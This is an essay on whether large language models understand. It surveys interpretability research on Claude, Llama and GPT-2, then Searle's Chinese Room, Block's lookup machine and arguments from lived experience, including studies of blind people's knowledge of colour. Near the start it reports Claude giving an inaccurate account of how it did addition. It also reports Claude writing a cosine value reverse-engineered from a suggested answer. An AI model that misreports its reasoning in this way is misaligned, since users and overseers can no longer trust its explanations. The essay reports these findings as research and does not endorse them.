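When asked for 36 + 59, Claude does two calculations at once to reach 95. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, because Claude has memorised, as many people have, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither calculation is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

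Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Claude had described the method taught in school, which is correct but isn't the one it used. The researchers think Claude learned to calculate and to explain separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in this process made the explanations match its own calculations.

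This is a problem for oral exams like Turing's, because Claude's explanation would satisfy the examiner but has little to do with how Claude adds numbers.

A defender can answer that people also misreport how they reach their decisions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the others, but none gave its position as a reason. So a false explanation doesn't prove that someone understands nothing. But if a child explains carrying correctly, we can usually expect her to use it on longer numbers, and Claude's explanation doesn't give us the same assurance.

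Written reasoning can be misleading too. The researchers gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although it is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The trace showed that Claude had divided 4 by 5 to get a value that would lead to the suggested answer.

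The best evidence for the other side is that Claude uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 in places where nobody has asked for a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

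A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help in either case. Claude has to recognise that the situation calls for addition, find the two numbers and add them. Doing this arguably matters more to understanding addition than being able to recite the school method. The researchers don't yet know how Claude recognises such situations.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings like these support attributing understanding to language models. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and divide it into three tiers based on what a model connects.

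| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, or a state that the model keeps up to date | Michael Jordan and basketball; the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit, a group of components that carries out a general procedure | Addition on a clock face |

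The evidence for the conceptual tier includes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge. Such a drastic change shows that the feature affects the output, but it reveals less about what the feature does at normal levels.

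Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in all three languages, so it evidently has an internal state for heat that isn't tied to the English word. But Mitchell and Krakauer require more of a concept, including knowledge of what causes what.

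The second tier is less convincing when the evidence is only a stored fact. In the model, activity in the Michael Jordan feature strengthens the basketball feature. But Beckmann and Queloz themselves distinguish understanding from accumulating facts, and someone can know that Jordan played basketball without understanding the game. The Othello network is a better example because each move can change several squares, and the network has to track them together.

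Their main example of the third tier is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. This works like addition on a clock face, here with 113 positions numbered from 0 to 112. Adding 55 and 71 gives 126, so the count wraps around from 112 to 0 and ends at 13.

There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums, and the network trained on only some of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

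Nanda and his colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations, for which it uses a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It does this on several circles at once, which turn at different speeds *k*. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* this score:

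score(*c*) = the sum, over all speeds *k*, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

The correct answer scores the maximum of 1 on every circle. Here are the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71 at two illustrative speeds, 1 and 20.

| Possible answer | Speed 1 | Speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

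On the slow circle, 13 and 14 score almost the same, and on the fast one, 13 and 30 do, but 13 clearly has the highest total. The network used five speeds.

Training also penalised large weights, which pushed the network from memorising towards a general method, because a general method needs less storage than thousands of separate answers. The researchers disabled either the general method or everything else at different points in training. They found that the method had formed while the memorised answers were still there, and that accuracy on new sums rose sharply as the network lost those answers.

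This result shows that a network trained on examples can do more than memorise them. Beckmann and Queloz say that the network also meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That is harder to accept, because the number 113 is built into the network's weights. It would need more training to add on a clock with 114 positions, whereas a person who grasped why the numbers start again at 0 could switch at once. The network therefore understands very little by Woodward's standard, which is the ability to say what would happen if things were different.

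Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this criticism. They call the network's understanding "crystallized", meaning that training has fixed it, and contrast it with the "fluid" ability to discover a new rule when a problem requires one. In 2025 they thought language models generally had trouble discovering new rules. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that judgement look out of date.

### A "bag of heuristics"

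A network trained only on clock sums is likely to learn one neat method. Language models have to learn thousands of other things too, and their arithmetic appears to be less tidy. Lindsey and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others, who found that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Each heuristic responds to some pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more likely.

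*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports that in Llama 3 such heuristics work only for a limited range of numbers. But it describes a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues that found a general method in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. This model does many kinds of addition with the same 28 neurons. Asked which month comes eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, although a circle of 12 would seem more natural for months.

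These findings conflict less than they seem to. A heuristic that tells whether a sum is odd or even gives the same information as a circle that repeats every two steps. A circle that repeats every five steps also gives only part of the answer, because it puts 14 in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. If the partial answers together determine every sum, they amount to an algorithm, even if each one alone looks like a trick. If they leave gaps, the model will fail on some sums that someone who understood addition could do. Calling the method a heuristic doesn't settle which is true, so researchers have to find out where it stops working.

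### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models typically rely on many mechanisms at once. They compare a model to a jury that meets over several days, with new jurors every morning who have only the notes left by earlier jurors. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to give one verdict on the last day. The days correspond to the model's layers, and the notes to the information each layer passes on. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement "polyphony", a term they take from the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin, who thought that the characters in Dostoevsky's novels speak for themselves and that the author's own view doesn't overrule theirs.

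Some of these mechanisms can replace one another. To complete "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 has to supply "Mary". Certain components copy the name from earlier in the sentence, and if researchers suppress one, others take over. In 2026, another group searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task without the rest, with a penalty for reusing connections. It found several sets that had little in common, so the ability was not confined to any one of them.

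Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we learn less from one correct answer by a model than from the same answer by a person. A version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on the actors' names. When researchers replaced a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review, the model often reversed its classification.

A wrong answer is similarly ambiguous. The model may lack the right mechanism, fail to activate it, or apply it to the wrong case, as the taxi network did when it lost track of its position. It may also be unable to do enough computation before it must answer. Or other mechanisms may outweigh the right one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are plausible. The model was therefore less likely to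 accept the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. In another study, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised models' accuracy at balancing brackets from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret the "potemkin" case in which GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and recognised the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues saw only an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think the model may have had the relevant knowledge without that knowledge controlling what it wrote. We can't tell from the test which interpretation is right, but both imply that a good definition is poor evidence that a model can use the concept.

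Denying that a model understands whenever we find it using a simple trick would be just as hasty. Claude's estimate of 92 is rough, but combined with the last digit it gives the correct sum.

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the answer. Sound circuitry is their term for internal organisation that matches the relevant structure of the subject and is reliable across a stated range of cases. They think doctors and others who have to decide whether to trust a model need a concept like this.

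Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had it choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Their trace of its internal activity showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is evidence that the diagnosis controlled the answer, though only for one textbook case.

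One objection is that the human brain also does many things at once. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that people's abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out and spot mistakes in it. This is true often enough to be useful, though Griggs and Cox's card experiment shows that people, too, can correctly apply a rule about drinking but fail to apply another rule with the same logic.

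Their argument is strongest against relying on a single question. Behaviour becomes much more informative with enough varied questions, as changing the actors' names showed. Defenders could also use the argument to excuse any failure, by saying that the model has hidden knowledge that other mechanisms outweighed. Queloz and Beckmann's definition rules this out, because under it a model understands in a given case only if the sound mechanism controls the answer.

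### Evidence about newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, fairly small versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Queloz and Beckmann treat the results as proof that models of this design can form such mechanisms. They also cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better, partly because they have room to learn procedures for rare tasks. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar mechanisms in newer models, but this evidence doesn't show which of those models' answers depend on them.

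Long reasoning makes a model's answers harder to trace. Each trace above explains one word or number, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Some researchers have studied reasoning more broadly. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study in which Venhoff and colleagues found that the base model already had the internal activity behind steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. They trained a simple classifier to choose the next step and adjusted the base model's activity accordingly, which closed most of the gap with the reasoning model. So a base model may have the abilities a problem requires but fail because it doesn't use them at the right time.

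Companies increasingly include evidence about internal mechanisms in their technical reports for new models, according to Queloz and Beckmann. Outsiders can rarely repeat those experiments.

### Computation and meaning

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say they only describe a computation. Researchers labelled some features "Texas" after reading the texts that activate them, but the features would do the same thing without the label. The trace shows how one internal state leads to another, but not what makes any of them about Texas.

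Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection from an anonymous reviewer. Someone with the right knowledge could find jet streams in the numbers a climate model produces, even if none of its variables stands for them. We wouldn't say the climate model understands jet streams, so why say the Othello network understands the board?

They reply that the network stores the board in a form that simple probes can read, that the layout of this internal board resembles the real one, and that the network uses this board to choose its moves. They haven't tested whether the network relies on the layout, but the evidence that it uses the board is strong. That evidence answers the doubt about whether the network represents the board at all, but it doesn't establish understanding. Engineers could give a climate model a variable for the jet stream's position that its forecasts depend on, and few people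 would say the model understood jet streams.

Beckmann and Queloz draw on philosophers such as Coelho Mollo and Millière to explain what makes an internal state about something. These philosophers argue that training can give a state the function of representing that thing. Circuit tracing can support this account by finding states that play this role in the model. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responds to pictures as well as text, so it is connected to more than words. But circuit tracing cannot prove that having such a function is enough for meaning.

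Feser, who follows Searle, would say that a trace of features activating one another isn't evidence of understanding. On his view, we should expect such a trace from a system that responds only to the form of symbols. A more detailed trace wouldn't change his mind, because his objection applies to anything a computer does by running a program.

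## Can running a program ever amount to understanding?

Feser takes his objection from John Searle, who thought that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program. Searle supported this claim in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) with a thought experiment known as the Chinese Room.

### The man with the rulebook

The thought experiment began as a criticism of claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built to answer questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, we say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same with stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

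Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, but he doesn't. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he has followed the rules just as a computer runs a program. Searle concluded that a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running a program either.

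In 1984 he turned this into an argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. In slightly simpler words:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules apply to symbols because of their form and not because of what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce contents.
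4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise.

The argument applies to every program, however well it performs, because a better program only gives the man a better rulebook. For a language model, the rulebook would contain the weights. The man would replace each Chinese token with its list of numbers, do the multiplications and additions, and roll dice to choose the next token from the final probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would spend about 5,500 years on each token without learning any Chinese.

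Searle's argument also applies regardless of what the model was trained on. Bender and Koller's octopus argument doesn't cover a model that learns from captioned pictures, but Searle's does, because pictures, like text, reach the program as numbers.

### Could the whole system understand?

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. The system also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and it may understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

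Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

The last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do something that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who says that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball. Most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves.

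The philosopher David Cole strengthens the objection with questions about the speaker. If someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions don't influence them. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does.

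Searle considers the idea that his head might contain a second subsystem that understands Chinese. He says the only reason to believe this is that a program produces the right answers, and whether that is enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody wants to say stomachs understand.

This complaint is fair, because the systems reply gives no positive reason to think the system understands. But Searle set out to prove that running the program produces no understanding, and he has shown only that it produces none in the man.

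### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers.

Searle answers that the man could be inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

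According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but that other kinds might still work. Many philosophers think that what an internal state is about depends on its causes, whether or not anyone knows them. If they are right, it doesn't matter that the man doesn't know about the camera.

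*Humans understand what AI cannot*, an essay that draws on Searle, presents the case of Helen Keller as support for his view. Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 18 months, first copied the finger movements for "doll" without knowing that words existed. She grasped what words were for when her teacher held one of her hands under running water while spelling "water" into the other. But both the feel of the water and the spelling reached Keller's brain as nerve signals, and the combination gave her something that the spelling alone had not. Searle would say that her brain could turn such signals into understanding and a computer can't. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains, and his example of the man in the robot doesn't establish it.

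In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. The argument is that if the speaker understands, the program must too.

Searle now gives the man a huge set of water pipes, arranged like the connections in that brain, and instructions for which valves to turn. The right answers come out, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that copying the pattern of firing leaves out what matters, the brain's power to cause understanding.

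The pipes are much less persuasive than the original room. We could trust the man's word that he didn't understand Chinese, but we can't ask the pipes, so we have only our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. We might feel the same way about brain cells if we looked at them closely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which a disease destroys the neurons of a patient called Otto one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio, following a program. Every replacement does what the old neuron did, so Otto talks as he always has. If running a program can't produce understanding, Otto must at some point stop understanding what he says, but it is hard to say when, or whether he would notice. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described the result as a person who keeps speaking normally but eventually stops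 meaning anything by it.

Some critics also think the room seems not to understand because it is so slow. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce these waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. The room might mislead us in the same way, since the man takes 5,500 years to produce one token. However, speed doesn't seem essential to understanding. If we met creatures who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

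The brain simulator reply challenges Searle's claim that no program could ever be enough for understanding. Someone who accepts the reply can still deny that language models understand, because these models do not simulate brains.

### What are we attributing to other people?

According to the other minds reply, we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should do the same for a computer that behaves equally well. This is the complaint about double standards from the discussion of exams.

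Searle replies that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argues that a program can run and give the right answers without any understanding, so we must be attributing more than a running program and its answers.

This answer works only if the Chinese room argument has already shown that a program can give all the right answers without understanding, which someone who accepts the systems reply won't grant. It also leaves us unable to say what difference real understanding makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two creatures always behave alike, and only one of them really understands, natural selection can't favour the one that does. It would then be puzzling that we evolved real understanding at all.

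Searle can reply that evolution had only biological materials to work with, and that in those materials the behaviour and the understanding occur together. This reply is consistent, but we would need to know what about the materials matters for understanding.

### Searle's biological view

Searle thought machines can understand, since he considered the brain a machine. He allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too. Whether Martians could understand with brains of a quite different chemistry was, he said, "an empirical question". But he denied that a program is enough by itself. He thought understanding depends on biology, as photosynthesis and milk production do. A computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

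Whether the comparison works depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. A simulated storm contains no water, but a computer that simulates a person adding 36 and 59 does get 95. Searle would say that "95" is a number only to the people who read it. His critics would say that understanding is more like addition, and the examples of milk and sugar can't show who is right.

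Searle also never said which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding. So if Martians arrived who spoke fluently, we wouldn't know what to look for in their heads to tell whether they understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker answers that the relevant powers seem to lie in how the brain's cells are connected and what information they process. He cites a story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

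Other critics attack the step from the first premise to the conclusion. A program that isn't running is purely formal, but a running one is a physical process in which some events cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a cake.

The parody shows that a formal description can specify something with more than formal properties. But a recipe calls for flour, while a program can run on silicon, water pipes or, in an example Searle borrows from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, toilet paper and small stones. When these run the same program, they share only a pattern of causes and effects. Searle thinks this pattern is not enough for understanding, and Chalmers thinks it could be. The Chinese Room doesn't settle the disagreement,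 because someone who already accepts Chalmers's view will say that the pattern in the room understands Chinese.

### Do learned rules make a difference?

Schank's team wrote their program's rules by hand, but a language model's rules are produced by training and consist of numbers that researchers can examine. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, the journalist Robert Wright argues that this fatally undermines the Chinese Room.

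Wright says that training leads a model to build something the room lacks, a map on which words with similar meanings are close together. His example map has only two dimensions.

| Word | Lethality | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake | 8 | 3 |
| Scorpion | 5 | 2 |
| Tiger | 10 | 10 |

Searle said that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics". Wright concludes that this is no longer true. A language model gives each word a position on a map, and Wright thinks this position does a similar job to the information about the word's meaning in a human brain. On a simplified map, "rattlesnake" is about 3.2 units from "scorpion" and 7.3 from "tiger". A real model's map has thousands of dimensions.

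But "lethality" and "speed" are Wright's labels. The man's rulebook would list the numbers 8 and 3 beside one unfamiliar character and 5 and 2 beside another. He could calculate the distance between them without discovering that either was an animal, so the map would only give him more symbols.

Searle's defenders can also say that the origin of the rules is irrelevant, because the argument is about what happens when someone follows them. They could add that training is itself a program, so the man could also do the pretraining by hand and, after an extremely long time, produce a trained language model while still not knowing Chinese.

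This reply is right about the man, but it doesn't account for Searle's qualification that no program is enough "by itself". The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory would apparently allow a learning machine to have such states. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that training can give a model states that are about the world. On views like these, the same program could have content if training produced it and none if it arose by chance. Searle's conclusion would then be true, but a trained model might still understand.

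Wright's other evidence is that some models can now recognise an apple through a phone's camera and then suggest desserts to make with it. This is the robot reply with a real machine instead of an imaginary one. Searle's answer to the robot reply and Fodor's objection to that answer both apply here too.

Researchers' ability to examine the numbers matters more. Searle complained that people had no grounds for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding except its answers and its program. Researchers have since found other grounds in trained networks. The Othello network has an internal state that matches the board, and when researchers edited that state, the network's moves changed as they had predicted. We can also use this kind of evidence to distinguish such a network from a stomach.

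Wright's evidence won't persuade anyone who accepts Searle's third premise, since the man in the room could make the same edits by changing numbers in his rulebook and learn nothing about Othello. Wright is therefore too quick to call Searle's argument "dead". His evidence does strengthen the systems reply for people who already doubted that the man's ignorance shows that the whole system understands nothing.

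### Block's machine and the storage calculation

People who say that language models only retrieve what they have memorised often have in mind a different machine, like the one Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

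The machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on its capacity to give sensible ones.

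A language model can't be such a machine, for the same reason that Goldstein and Stanovsky's chatbot Z couldn't be a table of stored replies. It couldn't store enough conversations. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 100 tokens, about 75 English words, is

50,000<sup>100</sup> = 5<sup>100</sup> × 10<sup>400</sup> ≈ 10<sup>470</sup>

If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes up 16 bits, the model can hold about 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits in total.

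Nearly all those strings are nonsense, so the table could leave them out. Suppose, as a low estimate, that only two tokens would make sense at each point in a message. That still leaves 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, sensible messages. Even with only one bit for each, the table would take up more than 10<sup>17</sup> times as much space as GPT-3. A model a thousand times larger would still be far too small to hold the table.

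Block knew his machine was impractical. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, but said this didn't matter because one counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence, even if nobody could ever build it. But the size of the table rules out the claim that a real chatbot works this way.

So a model that responds sensibly to whatever people type must work out most of its replies by some method that covers many cases. It may still answer common questions from memory, and its method may be poor. The calculation doesn't rule out the hybrid Block suggests, which combines a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. To find out how good a model's methods are, we need to test it with altered questions and trace its circuits.

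The calculation also doesn't affect Searle's argument, which doesn't assume that the man looks up finished answers. Searle argues that the man could follow any rules, including ones that work out a new reply to every question, and still not understand Chinese.

Block's view differs from Searle's. He thinks his machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the flaw is in how simple its processing is. He also claims, without arguing for it in the paper, that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even with a person inside doing the work. He judges a system by whether the causes and effects among its states mirror those among our mental states. Someone who agrees with Block therefore has good reason to look inside a language model, whereas Searle would say nothing we find in its program could be enough for understanding.

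## Does understanding require lived experience?

Searle thought understanding depends on the biology of the brain. Other sceptics put more weight on lived experience. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that when someone says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin, and have perhaps been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. ChatGPT can produce the sentence without having had any of these experiences.

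"Humanist" is a convenient name for views of this kind, though not everyone who holds them may use it, and some humanists think a machine could one day meet their conditions. The views are easy to confuse, but each proposed ingredient of understanding needs its own argument. An expert quoted by Trinity College Dublin in 2025 says that for a language model, "drinking red wine on Valentine's Day" is only a probable string of words, while for us it involves the experience of taste, action, culture and common sense. A lifelong teetotaller understands the phrase well, so the taste can't be essential. Someone who had never heard of Valentine's Day would miss the point until a friend explained it. Humanists have offered at least four arguments for different ingredients.

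### What a life is supposed to add

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued from the 1960s onwards that skill comes from having a body and dealing with situations, and that nobody can write it down as rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her, while an experienced driver hears and feels when to change, and may drive worse if she stops to think about the rule. Dreyfus was criticising AI programs with hand-written rules, and language models don't work that way. But in 1988 he and his brother Stuart also wrote about neural networks, arguing that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours that could get hurt.

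The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI was that "computers don't give a damn". He was discussing programs that were supposed to understand ordinary language. Suppose a story is about a man who betrays a friend to save his job. Haugeland thought that readers could understand the story only if they cared what sort of people they themselves were, because otherwise they couldn't see what was at stake for the man.

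Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, developed this idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought computers were superb at "reckoning", or calculation, but lacked judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right. If a system with judgement calculates that a patient is 300 years old, it rejects the answer because people don't live that long. Smith thought that a system without that commitment doesn't know what its symbols are about.

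Another claim is that no one can fully understand the word for a sensation, such as "tickle", without having felt it. The best-known argument for a similar claim is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded in 1982 that the physical facts aren't all the facts. A humanist needs only the weaker conclusion that Mary's books left something out. David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight. His reply helps defend physicalism, but it does little to show that a language model could understand colour words, because Lewis agreed that lessons couldn't have given Mary those abilities.

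The remaining claim is that understanding people requires lived experience. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Readers usually take him to mean that words make sense only within a form of life, which is the needs, habits and reactions that speakers share.

The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo gave an example of what a person can miss without lived experience. Older Ilongot men in the Philippines told him they used to cut off people's heads because of the rage they felt in grief. He thought this was too simple and spent about 14 years looking for a deeper explanation. In 1981 his wife, Michelle, fell to her death during fieldwork, and he felt rage as well as sorrow. He decided that the men had meant what they said.

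### Grief, coffee, chess and prime numbers

How plausible these claims are depends heavily on what there is to understand.

| Subject | What someone can learn without living through it | What experience seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Definitions, proofs and how to use them | Nothing obvious |
| Chess | How to judge a position and find good moves | What it is like to want to win |
| The taste of coffee | Which coffees people find bitter, and why | The taste, and the ability to recognise it |
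| Grief | What bereaved people often say, do and need | The feeling, and noticing what nobody has described |

Prime numbers are a challenge to the view that understanding requires lived experience, because nobody can see or touch one. Defenders of this view can cite the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez, who argued in 2000 that people build arithmetic on bodily experiences such as collecting objects into piles. That may well be how children learn arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that a system that learned it another way would fail to understand why 7 is prime.

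Chess was one of Dreyfus's favourite examples. He and his brother had the international master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, so he can't have been working through rules consciously. This supports the claim that experts don't follow rules they could state. But chess programs, which have no bodies, now beat every human player, and some of them learned entirely by playing against themselves. Haugeland's supporters can say that a program doesn't understand what a game is to the players, because it doesn't mind losing. It is much harder to say that it doesn't understand the position on the board, since a grandmaster who no longer cares about winning still understands the position.

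The claim about sensations is strongest in the case of coffee. Someone born without a sense of smell could become an authority on roasting and still not know the flavor her customers enjoy. The other three claims add little to this example, because a person can know the taste of coffee without making it well, caring about it or sharing it with anyone.

Grief involves all four: it has a characteristic feeling, it exists only where something mattered, its customs differ from place to place, and sitting with a bereaved friend takes some skill. Rosaldo's case is good evidence that experience can teach what years of study did not. He learned from his own loss that grief can include rage, but people who have never lost a husband or wife can learn this from the essay he wrote. The humanist will answer that these readers use their own memories of loss or anger to follow him, while a language model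 has only the essay and other texts like it.

### What people born blind know about colour

Researchers can study what people understand about a kind of experience they have never had. John Locke thought a blind man could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and yet suppose that yellow was their texture. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported in 1985 that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, lectured on Newton's optics at Cambridge in the early 1700s.

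Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' piles were very similar for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less so for colour (0.35). When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, while blind people made no such groups.

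Sighted people also found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues think blind people instead worked out most of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, and so judged that bats have skin like mammals and a shape like birds. This method works poorly for colour because closely related animals, such as polar bears and grizzlies, can have quite different colours.

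Kim, Aheimer and colleagues then looked for a deeper knowledge of colour in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to the National Eye Institute's summary, *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), blind people understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two cars are less likely to match than two stop signs. Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society that they made similar inferences about objects that were new to them. Yet in one study, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, concluded that conversation teaches people more about how colour works than about which things have which colour, the reverse of what Locke's followers expected.

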